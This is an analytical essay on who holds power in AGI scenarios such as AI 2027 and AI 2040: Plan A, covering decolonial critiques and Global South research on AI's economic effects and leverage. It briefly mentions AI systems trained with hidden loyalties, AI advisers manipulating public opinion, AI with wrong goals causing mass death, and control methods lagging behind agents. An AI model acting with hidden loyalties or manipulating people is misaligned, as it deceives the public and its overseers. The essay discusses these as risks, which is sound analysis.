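The example in the same passage supports Alexander's description. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The US president calls Xi, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. No other government plays a part in the decision.

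The blog post criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling such disputes. If only the US and China vote, nothing breaks a tie, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. The critic particularly doubts that China would let a group of democracies outvote it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still considered the loose arrangement significantly better than no deal.

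In interviews, Kokotajlo gives some other countries a larger role. He told Lawfare that data-centre inspectors might come from Singapore and Switzerland as well as from the US and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the deal would eventually include all countries that control a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and each would regulate its own companies. Most African and Latin American countries have neither, so they would probably join the deal as recipients.

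A country's ability to refuse depends on what it controls. In Alexander's account, the US and China tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers, so a country that stayed out would struggle to get new chips. He calls the places that make chips outside the US and China "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman disagrees, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have leverage and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Friedman is more convincing here, because the plan depends on controlling nearly all new chips. If Taiwan's government refused to cooperate, the US and China would have to make it an offer or coerce it, and either would be a major event in the story.

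Canada and Mongolia have much less bargaining power. In Plan A, the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so that they are easy to destroy. Kokotajlo explains that if the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's sites, so the owners would destroy their own chips first. The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy.

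Friedman objects that the project treats the hosts as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". The objection is fair, since the project picked them because they could not stop a neighbour's army. Mongolia could bargain over its own terms, and presumably get a good price, but it could not veto the plan. If it refused, the US could look for another site or do without this safeguard, which Kokotajlo considers useful but not essential.

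### Do openness and wider access give people power anyway?

The project's best reply is that people can gain power without taking part in the negotiations. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the transparency rules would give people who don't control AI systems more of a say. His example is the US Supreme Court, which can hardly judge whether a president is using AI unconstitutionally if it doesn't know how the AI works or what it is doing.

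In the project's supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, new models come only from research data centres that log their activity. Anyone can buy compute there, run experiments on half-trained models, or pay an AI to search the logs and write a report. To prevent theft of the finished models, only about a megabyte of data per second can leave the data centres, and users bid in an ongoing auction to get their requests through. A free public database keeps a copy of everything that leaves.

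In AI 2040: Plan A, only those who can pay get to ask questions, but anybody can read the answers. A union in Nairobi could study what a bank in New York had paid to find out, but might not be able to afford its own enquiry.

Organisations with technical expertise would benefit from this. In the post *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who ran a months-long review of loss-of-control risk at AI companies complains that outside evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish. In the 2031 example, nonprofits around the world learn of the Chinese breakthrough quickly, and independent risk assessors support a ban. They are a source of pressure, although American regulators want the same ban and might have won it alone. No named campaign or nonprofit exerts even that much pressure in AI 2027.

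Information is most useful to people who have some power. A court that learns of an abuse can issue an order, and a rival company that sees a new algorithm can copy it. But a citizen of a country with no AI companies and weak courts may learn exactly how the US and China train their systems and still be unable to change anything.

The supplement similarly acknowledges that in a crisis today, hard power lies with the AI company or the government, "not with the people", whatever the company has promised its users. As a remedy, it proposes that many companies in many countries offer similar AI systems. Companies would then have to compete for users, and people whose government fed them propaganda might be able to turn to a foreign AI that told them the truth.

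That would be better than depending on one company. But switching products gives customers influence over the seller, not the treaty. A government that wanted to mislead its citizens would also have good reason to block foreign AIs. The supplement concedes that governments could still train hidden loyalties into AI systems if Washington and Beijing colluded to conceal this.

A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes this worry further, arguing that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the governments carrying it out keep more for themselves, and asking why they would choose the generous version. One of the authors answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, are much less bad than one global dictator. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a dictatorship, but it doesn't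 explain why the governments would choose the more generous plan.

The critics also fear surveillance, which would matter to anyone organising against a government. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that data centres serving customers would be watched no more than they are today. The blog post disputes this, arguing that monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to what people send to their AIs. It reports that consumer services guaranteed to keep no records would be limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute worldwide, against 100 billion for services without that guarantee. If both figures are right, the fully private share is about a millionth of the total.

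Plan A also bans new open-weight models near the frontier, which people could otherwise download and run on their own machines. Under the ban, small countries could use the best AI but not hold a copy that nobody else could switch off. The author who replied to the blog post said the plan would still work acceptably without this ban and with far more private use.

### A dividend is not a vote

In Plan A, growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit it to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading compute permits. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme falls in prices.

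The dividend may also be the one important step that voters take themselves. Alexander writes that the electorate solves the problem of lost jobs by creating the dividend. He attributes the political will to trustworthy AI forecasters, which convince voters, politicians and the media that such policies will work. These forecasters resemble the AI advisers in AI 2027 that made people happy to lose their jobs, but outsiders can inspect how companies trained the forecasters, which gives voters some protection against manipulation.

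Once the dividend exists, it gives people money but little control. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares a basic income with two alternatives: a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the public, and a scheme that gives each citizen capital of their own. Both give people more control than a basic income, though any shares they own might carry no vote. In an extreme version, citizens would own equipment fitted with kill switches, whereas in Plan A the two governments hold the kill switches.

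Americans who live on the dividend can still vote for politicians who promise to protect it, but most of them can no longer strike. The position of people elsewhere is less clear. According to a footnote in the scenario, the average human is about 200 times richer by the end of the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. The average could rise that much even if many people got very little, and people in poorer countries can't vote in the American elections that might decide how much of the wealth leaves the United States.

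| Group | What it receives | What it can decide or block | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US president | A verified slowdown | Proposes the deal, bargains with Xi, can destroy China's new data centres | Decision-maker |
| China's leaders | Time and research to catch up | Accept the deal, agree to bans, can destroy America's new data centres | Decision-maker |
| American voters | The dividend | Question the candidates; create the dividend, in Alexander's account | Source of pressure in 2028, decision-maker on the dividend |
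| Nonprofits and risk assessors | Access to research | Call for bans | Source of pressure |
| Chip-making countries | A place in the deal | Could withhold chips or equipment, but don't | Affected population |
| Canada and Mongolia | Payments, jobs, a share of the AI economy | Perhaps their price | Affected population |
| Most other countries | AI access and a share of the wealth | Have little weight in decisions on bans | Affected population |
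| Displaced American workers | The dividend | Nothing as workers | Affected population |
| Unions | Nothing specific | Nothing | Absent from Kokotajlo's and Alexander's accounts |

The decision with the longest-lasting consequences comes around 2040. Alexander explains that once experts are very confident that the AIs share human aims, governments give them the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy. Before the handover, each country with AIs either gives them its own values or lets companies and individuals choose. Alexander doesn't explain who chooses for a country without AIs.

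His account mentions no referendum on the handover. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, because ordinary people could not understand and consent to such a change within a year or two of the scientific breakthrough behind it. The kill switches would not help them much either, because they exist to undo a broken deal between two governments. An electorate that changed its mind in 2041 would presumably need the AIs' agreement to reverse the handover.

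## What do decolonial critics object to?

In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, most countries outside the United States and China have little say in what happens to them. They receive foreign aid, data centres or a share of the wealth, and in one ending they are attacked with biological weapons. Decolonial critics recognise this pattern from colonial history. They object that a few people in rich countries write the future for everybody else. Most of their criticism concerns essays by AI company leaders and talk about AGI in general, so only some of it applies to these two scenarios.

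### What outlasted the colonies

Decolonial critics start from the idea of coloniality, the persistence of colonial hierarchies in knowledge, work and power after formal empire. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) observed in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* that even after most colonies in the Americas, Asia and Africa had won political independence, most of the world's exploited people still belonged to the "races" and nations into which colonisers had sorted those they conquered.

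Quijano argues that colonisers divided work by race, which decided who earned wages, who farmed or traded independently, and who was a serf or a slave. People came to see the racial categories as natural and forgot the history of power behind them. The hierarchy could therefore continue without a colonial governor to enforce it.

Colonisers treated knowledge similarly, suppressing local ways of producing it while taking whatever they could use about mining and farming. Later they taught selected people European ways of thinking, which became attractive because they gave access to power. Quijano calls this a colonisation of the imagination. Colonised people came to want "development", or catching up with Europe, for themselves.

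Quijano also criticises a European idea of knowledge in which a reasoning subject studies an object outside itself. Europeans assumed that only their own culture could contain subjects, so everybody else was either "totally absent" or present only as an object. A group that an AGI scenario leaves out, or includes only as an affected population, is in a very similar position. Adding a paragraph about grateful or worried Africans would therefore not answer his objection.

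The theory fits the AGI race imperfectly. Quijano named Europeans, their North American descendants and, outside the West, mainly Japan as the chief beneficiaries of the world order, but China's leaders are now among the main decision-makers in AGI scenarios. China's chips, money and engineers explain its role more simply than coloniality does. Colonial history probably helps explain why so few other countries have these things, but that makes coloniality one distant cause among several. Quijano did not claim that it explained every kind of exploitation.

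### From colonial history to algorithms

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) applied this theory to AI in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. They argued that just as colonial powers took land and labour and controlled institutions, digital systems create new territories from which companies can extract data and cheap work. Developers inherit institutions and values from the colonial period and rarely question them, so AI can continue the old hierarchies without anybody intending it to. They called this "algorithmic coloniality".

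An analogy proves little by itself, so much depends on the critics' examples. They described the pattern in five areas: automated decisions, low-paid data work, the testing of unfinished systems, the making of international AI rules, and aid projects. In one case, the British firm Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Kenya and Nigeria that it meant to use in the United States and Britain. It chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Both are former British colonies, which fits the theory well. The pattern also occurs within rich countries. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir tested predictive policing without public approval, mostly to the detriment of African Americans.

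Mohamed and colleagues mentioned AGI only briefly. They complained that the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, covered autonomous weapons and AGI safety without mentioning that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such risks first. This is partly a claim about forecasting. They presented decolonial theory as a form of foresight, because people who know how earlier technologies harmed colonised populations should be quicker to see who will be harmed next. The theory plausibly helps to predict where harm will fall, but it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive or which company will build it.

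They also distinguished three approaches to decolonising knowledge, which would lead to different demands on the writer of an AGI scenario:

- Some decolonial thinkers reject imitation of the West. They would presumably refuse to treat AGI as humanity's shared goal.
- Others keep existing knowledge and add neglected kinds. They might ask for co-authors from Nairobi or São Paulo.
- Others examine science from the position of people at its margins. They would ask whose needs and assumptions shaped the story.

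Only the second approach comes close to a call for more characters in scenarios. Mohamed and colleagues also warned against dividing the world into "the West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. Anyone trying to make a scenario more inclusive could easily make either mistake.

### What Barkett finds in two essays

In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (February 2026), Barkett applies this criticism to AGI by examining two essays that company leaders posted on their personal websites in autumn 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggests that superintelligence could be a few thousand days away. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much longer essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is about the good that powerful AI could do.

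Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording, framing and omissions of a text support the position of whoever produced it. After studying each essay separately, Barkett looks for features that they share despite their different styles, and finds four rhetorical operations:

- Self-exemption: the writer disowns the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. Altman spends one sentence admitting that the story won't be entirely positive.
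- Teleological naturalisation: the writer presents AGI as the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" and reduces decades of research and investment to the words "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there sooner.
- Qualified acknowledgement: the writer admits a problem, but the forecast stays the same. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, and still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years.
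- Implicit indispensability: the writer makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. "We" can mean humanity or the company. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett's main finding is that the two essays are very similar, even though OpenAI and Anthropic compete, differ in their attitudes to risk, and have reasons to sound different. Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the companies' shared position, not only from the two men's personalities. That is why the title calls the imaginary (a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future) compulsory.

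In the decolonial part of the argument, Barkett describes the people AGI is supposed to help as objects of this imagined future and not its subjects, an idea taken from the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni. Objects, in this sense, provide material for somebody else's answers, while subjects help decide which questions to ask. *Epistemic Freedom in Africa* (Ndlovu-Gatsheni, 2018) describes a division of labour in which African scholars collect raw data, scholars in Europe and North America turn the data into theories, and Africans then consume the theories. Ndlovu-Gatsheni uses "epistemic freedom" to mean the right to interpret the world from where one is.

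Amodei's essay supports this reading. Barkett cites Amodei's projection that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per person within a decade. Amodei also holds AI companies and "developed world policymakers" responsible for ensuring that the developing world is not left out, and mentions corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles. He worries that the people "least able to make good decisions" might opt out of AI and become an underclass. He means well, but he treats refusal as a sign of poor judgement, and a community could have sensible reasons to refuse.

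### How much can two essays show?

A close reading of two essays can establish what they contain and leave out, such as whether Altman mentions investors, but why they resemble each other is much harder to establish. Both writers run American AI companies, and they published within weeks of each other for much the same readers. They may have imitated each other or followed the habits of optimistic writing about technology. Barkett accepts that these factors may explain part of the resemblance, and that companies in a new industry can benefit from telling the same story.

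Barkett suggests studying other AI companies next, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A comparison with people who don't run AI companies would be more informative. If a health minister's speech about a malaria vaccine contained the same four operations, they would be features of hopeful writing in general and reveal little about AI companies.

Critics using this method may also find what they look for, because they can classify an admission of risk as "qualified acknowledgement" and the lack of one as overconfidence. Barkett proposes a sensible test, whether the admission narrows any of the claims that follow, but the result depends on one reader's judgement. The evidence for inevitability is also weaker in Amodei's essay than in Altman's. The passage in which Amodei describes where humanity was already headed is about democracy, not AGI, and includes the words "if not inevitably".

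*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". That phrase supports Barkett's reading better than anything quoted from the 2024 essay. But the later essay is mainly a warning about risk, so its treatment of risk can hardly be a brief concession to critics. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei fears that governments, companies and the public greatly underestimate what could go wrong. Barkett's findings therefore describe two essays more reliably than they describe how the two companies see the future.

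Most of the four operations also fit *AI 2027* badly. It presents the outcome as a choice, since its two endings depend on a committee vote. Its authors also do not run the company that builds the AI. The claim about objects and subjects fits much better.

### Is AGI the next development project?

In *Development, Knowledge Politics and Imagining the Future of AI in Africa* (2025), Selamawit Engida Abdella treats AGI as a continuation of the development policies that followed the Second World War. The essay was written for the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that works largely on Africa.

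In this account, US President Harry Truman reduced the very different societies of the Global South to a single condition, "underdevelopment", and prescribed more production through modern science. That made Western industrial life the goal for everybody. It also hid how much Western wealth had come from plunder, and left Africans dependent on the West while resources continued to leave the continent. Later programmes to spread computers and phones repeated the pattern, because outsiders again described Africa's problem as a lack of their technology. Abdella expects promises about AGI to do the same.

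The Social Science Research Council's *Flows Before Borders* (2026), the text of a lecture series, describes a similar double bind. People urge Africa to embrace the AI future while reminding it that it is not ready, and "gadgetry is invited to perform the work of politics and history".

Abdella mainly objects that Africans are concentrated in the tedious, badly paid and harmful parts of technological work, not that they are excluded from it. Africans have taken part in every technological revolution, often by force, and today Congolese children mine minerals for electronic devices while Kenyan data workers moderate content. Adding African beneficiaries to an AGI scenario would not address this.

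Many Africans also want what development promised, as Abdella acknowledges, and this is a difficulty for the critics. A mother who wants a malaria cure may prefer Amodei's future to any criticism of it. Critics who say she has absorbed a Western idea of the good life risk treating her as an object too.

Abdella's other complaint is about the word "intelligence". Colonial rulers and eugenicists ranked peoples by intelligence, which they usually judged by conformity to Western ideas of reason and productivity. In Zambia, being intelligent includes being socially responsible. If AI companies take abstract reasoning as the benchmark and try to exceed it, they could build a "superintelligence" that is unintelligent by Zambian standards.

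There is some evidence that current systems have a narrow cultural base. Research that Abdella cites found that language models perform psychological tasks most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that models wrote fluent, plausible text that reproduced racial hierarchies and excluded African traditions of knowledge. Obia (2025), in *The politics of locationality*, connects such biases to where companies develop AI.

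This evidence does not contradict a forecast of AGI, because forecasters usually define AGI by the work it can do. A system that designs better chips will change the balance of power even if people in Lusaka would not call it intelligent. Bias matters more when a scenario depends on people trusting an AI's judgement. In Scott Alexander's account of Plan A, for example, AI forecasters convince voters and politicians that new policies will work. If those forecasters had the biases that *Insidious by Design* describes, South Africans would have good reason to doubt them, and the plan might fail there.

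Abdella also describes AGI as existing mainly in imagination and discourse, and cites the journalist Karen Hao's argument that companies use the vague term to raise money. AI progress in 2026 has made AGI harder to dismiss. By contrast, *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also from the Global Center on AI Governance, describes AI as advancing fast and urges Africa to help shape the debate. Abdella's main criticism doesn't depend on AGI being imaginary, because the question of who decides about AGI is more urgent if it is coming soon.

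### The argument as premises and conclusions

None of these critics sets out the whole argument step by step, but their work combines into something like this:

1. A few people, mostly in American companies and research groups, write the influential accounts of AGI.
2. In those accounts most people benefit or suffer, but decide nothing.
3. This continues a colonial pattern in which some peoples interpret the world and others provide the material.
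4. People are entitled to a say in futures that others plan for them.
5. People outside the writers' circle know relevant things that the writers don't.
6. Influential accounts steer money and policy towards the futures they describe.

Each of the usual complaints about AGI scenarios rests on a different premise. Critics say the scenarios are unfair because the people they leave out are entitled to a say, that they may be inaccurate because they omit what those people know, and that they may help bring about what they describe because they influence money and policy.

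None of these conclusions strictly requires the premise about colonial history. Planning Bolivia's future without Bolivians would be unfair even if Bolivia had never been a colony. The history makes the complaint more serious because it shows that the exclusion is part of a pattern, which gives critics a reason to expect it to happen again.

### Does it follow that the story is wrong?

The course of AGI depends partly on what people choose, and a writer who knows little about a group may misjudge what that group will do. Eclipse forecasts don't have this problem. Astronomers in Chile can predict an eclipse over Kenya without consulting any Kenyans, because nothing Kenyans do affects it.

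Mohamed and colleagues give a small example from the 2019 summit of the G20, a group of large economies. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they felt that it did not represent their interests. Anyone who had assumed that developing countries would sign would have been wrong. But a scenario writer would need to know whether the refusal changed how data moved around the world before including it.

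Some decolonial thinkers consider a more ambitious claim. Ndlovu-Gatsheni quotes the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, who ask what would follow if the Global South now had "privileged insight into the workings of the world at large". If it did, scenarios written without people from the South would be systematically worse. The Comaroffs pose this as a question, and it seems too strong as a general rule. A content moderator in Nairobi probably knows better than a forecaster in California what would make moderators walk out, but has no similar advantage in estimating how fast algorithms will improve.

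Who wrote a scenario is a good reason to check it for particular mistakes, but weak evidence that it contains any. To show an error, a critic has to identify a group that would have changed a particular event. Barkett doesn't attempt this, and leaves aside whether the essays are accurate. Abdella is more willing to call claims about AGI unfounded, but cites the lack of an agreed definition, weak evidence and the companies' financial interests rather than the writers' nationality.

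Judging claims by their source would also damage the critics' own case. The Canadian and British governments funded the series in which Abdella's essay appeared, and *Decolonial AI* had two employees of an AI company among its authors, but these ties don't refute either work's arguments.

### Can a forecaster describe domination without endorsing it?

A forecast can describe concentrated power without endorsing it, and the AI Futures Project presents the small circle of decision-makers in *AI 2027* as a danger. Such a forecast may also be accurate. In Dean's projections, owners outside the United States and China hold only a small share of the world's AI compute. A scenario that gave the African Union a deciding vote on superintelligence would need to explain how it gained that power.

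The theory of coloniality gives some support to scenarios in which African and South American governments have little influence. If colonial hierarchies are as durable as Quijano believed, such scenarios should be more likely to come true. Mohamed and colleagues quote a very similar prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected most developing countries to become economic dependents of China or the United States. They treat it as a possible example of coloniality, not as a mistake.

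The critics can answer that a forecaster in 1900 who counted ships, factories and guns could have concluded that colonised peoples would have little effect on world politics. By the 1970s most of them had their own states, so the forecaster would have missed one of the largest political changes of the century. The forecaster could reply that the prediction would still have been mostly right for the next five years. The example is therefore a more serious warning for Plan A, which covers more than a decade, than for *AI 2027*, which covers only a few years. But colonised peoples had labour and land that the empires needed, whereas the scenarios assume that AI makes most workers unnecessary.

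A related reply is that adding powerless characters would mislead readers. Suppose a new edition of *AI 2027* included a Kenyan minister who gives a moving speech at a summit, but the Oversight Committee still votes the same way. Readers might wrongly believe that somebody was representing Africa. An American author who invented the speech would also be speaking for people without asking them, which is one of the mistakes that Mohamed and colleagues warn against.

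This reply answers a demand for more characters, but Barkett and Abdella mainly want something else. Barkett asks for institutions in which outsiders can challenge the companies' visions, and where the companies have to appear as businesses with interests of their own. Abdella wants Africans to imagine other futures for AI, including through fiction. The reply also doesn't defend the essays by Altman and Amodei, or Plan A, because these recommend a future or present one as desirable.

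### Do forecasts steer money and policy?

The critics' best answer to the forecaster is that predictions can affect what happens. Abdella argues that stories about AGI direct money and attention, and have already led to speculative policymaking that is very expensive and environmentally damaging. Barkett draws on the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how promises about a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that help fulfil them. If the critics are right, a forecaster can't defend a prediction of exclusion by pointing to its accuracy, because the prediction may have helped to cause the exclusion.

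The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for these particular texts is thin. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, while OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether the essay was meant to help close the funding round, was about a new model, was an attempt to coin a phrase, or was several of these. The timing fits the critics' theory but does not show that any investor paid more because of the essay, and investors could also judge OpenAI by its products.

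The phrase did spread. A day later, Morris (2024) reported the prediction in the business magazine Fortune, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* then used the term and linked it to the company's first television advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl. This shows that a chief executive's essay can become company messaging, which is part of what Barkett means by institutional backing. But OpenAI was repeating its own leader, so its use of the term is poor evidence of influence over governments or other companies.

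None of the critics discussed here cites a government that moved money from clinics to data centres because of an AGI forecast, or investors' records showing that such a forecast changed their decision.

So far, AGI stories may also have affected ordinary people in the Global South less than the phrase "colonisation of the imagination" suggests. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a survey based on 3,095 interviews, in which about two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. People who barely know the term have probably not absorbed Silicon Valley's picture of AGI. Any influence the stories have in South Africa more likely comes through officials, investors and researchers. Even these groups need not become resigned, since the Center has responded to the debate by helping to found an African research hub on AI safety,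 peace and security.

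## What do researchers and governments in the Global South expect from AGI, and what can they influence?

While decolonial critics ask who gets to imagine AGI, other researchers assume that companies may well build it and ask how it would affect poorer countries. Three papers published between December 2024 and March 2026 give different answers, partly because they disagree about how soon governments need to prepare. Governments have held summits, voted at the United Nations and planned shared computing centres. Some control things that AI companies want, but they have rarely used these to influence how the companies build AI.

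### Losing the loan before the job

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, expect AI to exclude many people in the Global South before it replaces them. They call a person economically invisible when the systems that run credit, procurement, insurance, logistics and public policy can't reliably observe or check that person's identity, transactions, quality of work or risk. A "machine-legible" person, by contrast, has a stable identity, traceable transactions and output that a computer can measure and compare.

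They hypothesise that as AI coordinates more of the economy and government, it will favour people it can check, because it optimises for what it can measure. Informal workers and small producers would lose out even if their work remained useful.

AI could hurt a worker's livelihood without automating her job. Suppose a woman in Lagos sells cooked food for cash and always pays her suppliers. Her lender starts using an AI system to decide who gets loans, and the system rejects her because it finds no record of her sales. Without the loan, she can't afford to register her business or take card payments, so she still has no records when she applies the next year and is rejected again.

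Office workers in highly digitised workplaces may lose their jobs before she does, because their work is already in a form AI can handle. Many physical jobs are safe until somebody makes cheap, reliable robots. But the kind of exclusion Lechuga López and Lara describe needs neither robots nor AGI, and they think it has already begun.

They sketch three futures:

- In the best one, location stops mattering. People in remote villages get the same diagnoses, teaching and expert advice as people in rich cities, and AI reduces corruption in government.
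- In the worst, the economy no longer needs large populations. Colonial powers depended on other people's labour, but the owners of AGI would not. Poorer regions would keep little of value except land and natural resources, which outsiders might extract with hardly any local help.
- In the future they consider most plausible, AI mainly enriches people who are already well off. Informal economies survive, but drift further from the systems that allocate credit, insurance and public services.

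Elites in the Global South would probably stay connected in all of these futures, so there would be a divide within countries as well as between them. A scenario that gave India's prime minister a bigger part could therefore change nothing for a street vendor in Delhi.

Lechuga López and Lara offer little evidence that AI excludes people in places with low incomes and weak institutions. Their world maps of income per person, political corruption and population show only that most people live in such places, and they otherwise rely on earlier research. A better test would compare loan approvals before and after lenders adopt AI, among people who repay equally well but have different records.

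Lending in Kenya provides some evidence against this hypothesis. For more than a decade, lenders there have used mobile-phone records to lend to people with no bank history. Newer AI systems can also process handwriting and speech, so they may depend less on standardised information than older software did. The hypothesis is more convincing for institutions that have to show proof to an auditor, since a well-informed AI estimate about a cash business would not be enough.

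### Why hurry?

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) want governments to act before highly capable AI arrives. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The authors use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks, which is close to AGI. They expected such systems in five to ten years, or between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034. Their definition of the Global South excludes China and Singapore but still covers more than 130 countries.

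They identify five vulnerabilities: weak state institutions, economies that depend on exports made with cheap labour, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures that Western ones already dominate.

Their economic argument is that AI could remove poorer countries' wage advantage. Companies in rich countries moved IT services and telemarketing abroad because workers there cost less. If AI does the work more cheaply still, the companies can bring it home, and robots may later let them bring factory work home too. Poorer countries would lose export income, while the gains would go mostly to countries that develop AI.

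Armed conflict could worsen even in countries that can't build AI weapons, because foreign backers might supply the weapons, as they have reportedly supplied drones to the warring sides in Sudan. Autocrats might prefer AI to soldiers, who can refuse an order or stage a coup. Abungu and colleagues doubt that corrupt courts and underfunded campaign groups could restrain such rulers. They also fear manipulation, citing a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did.

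The last risk they discuss is that AI with the wrong goals causes mass death, possibly human extinction. This has little to do with the five vulnerabilities, since it would threaten rich countries as much as poor ones. But they consider it particularly unjust for people to die because of a technology that others developed and mainly benefited from.

Abungu and colleagues fear that governments will know too much about their citizens, while Lechuga López and Lara fear that banks and insurers will know nothing about them. The vendor in Lagos could face both problems because they involve different data. The police need her face and her messages, but the bank needs her accounts.

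Generalising about 130 countries is risky. Uruguay has far stronger institutions than Sudan, and not every country has call centres to lose. But the argument about exports is fairly specific, and a government can check it against its own trade figures.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws would give enough protection. People can get around a block on a foreign AI service with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, and the data centres that run the service may be abroad. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI in its own country. They therefore advise governments to try to influence the technology during its development by appointing expert groups specifically to study highly capable AI, writing policies for its risks, and forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. They also want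 researchers and civil society to take part.

### A development issue or an emergency?

Danish, who publishes under a single name, works at the South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) doesn't treat AGI as a separate prospect. Danish sees a distinct possibility that AI will turn out to be another "normal technology", because better models don't automatically produce economic gains. Danish also warns that many people who make grand predictions about AI have a financial interest in them.

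The paper gives Danish's own views, but South Centre holds similar ones. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South.

From this perspective, the urgent problems are already here. About 94 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, but only 23 percent in low-income countries. Closing the gap by 2030 would cost an estimated $2.6–2.8 trillion. Another 1.2 billion people in developing countries will reach working age within a decade, and many may not find work. Danish recommends teaching digital skills, giving people a share of the value of their data, and combining binding and voluntary rules that governments can revise as they learn more.

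Abungu and colleagues would reply that by the time the evidence is available, the companies will have made the important choices. Lechuga López and Lara take a third position, staying agnostic about when AGI will arrive because the exclusion they describe could worsen even without AGI.

Evidence from 2026 supports the case for hurrying. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), cites a UN scientific panel's report that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase each year. The panel added that reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.

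Danish's doubts are about economic effects, so faster progress in software doesn't refute them. A country where three-quarters of the population is offline might feel little direct effect for years. A country that exports services would feel the effects sooner, because a call centre in Manila loses its contract when a client in Ohio switches to AI, even if AI spreads slowly in the Philippines.

The three papers' recommendations conflict less than their expectations do. A small expert group costs almost nothing compared with the trillions of dollars for internet access, so a government could have both. But officials have limited attention, and so far they have given most of it to development. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most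 other groups ranked safety first.

### What could these countries withhold?

Abungu and colleagues urge governments to use their leverage, but mostly describe ways to persuade. Persuasion is weaker than leverage, which depends on controlling something AI developers need. A government has the most leverage when few others control the same thing and when it can act faster than buyers can find a substitute.

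| Asset | Main holders in the Global South | How concentrated | How quickly they could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Congo (cobalt), Chile (copper), Indonesia (nickel) | High for a few minerals | Weeks to stop exports; buyers may need years to open new mines |
| Chip assembly and testing | Malaysia, the Philippines, Vietnam | Moderate, with larger centres in Taiwan and China | Days, at great cost to local workers and firms |
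| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, India, Brazil, Malaysia | Low, since many countries can offer sites | Slowly before construction, quickly afterwards |
| User markets | India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria | Many users in a few countries, but much of the spending is elsewhere | Days to block a service |
| UN votes | Every member state | Very low | Months to years |
| Downloadable models | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Low for users, high for the developers of the best models | Immediately |

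Minerals are the closest thing governments in the Global South have to leverage over AGI. In February 2025 Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports to raise the price, and later replaced the ban with quotas. This showed that a poor country can quickly affect a world market, but Congo was not bargaining over AI, and most cobalt goes into batteries. China used its dominance in rare earths more forcefully that year, during its trade dispute with the United States. If China counts as part of the Global South, this is arguably the clearest example of such leverage, but China's leaders already have a large part in AGI scenarios.

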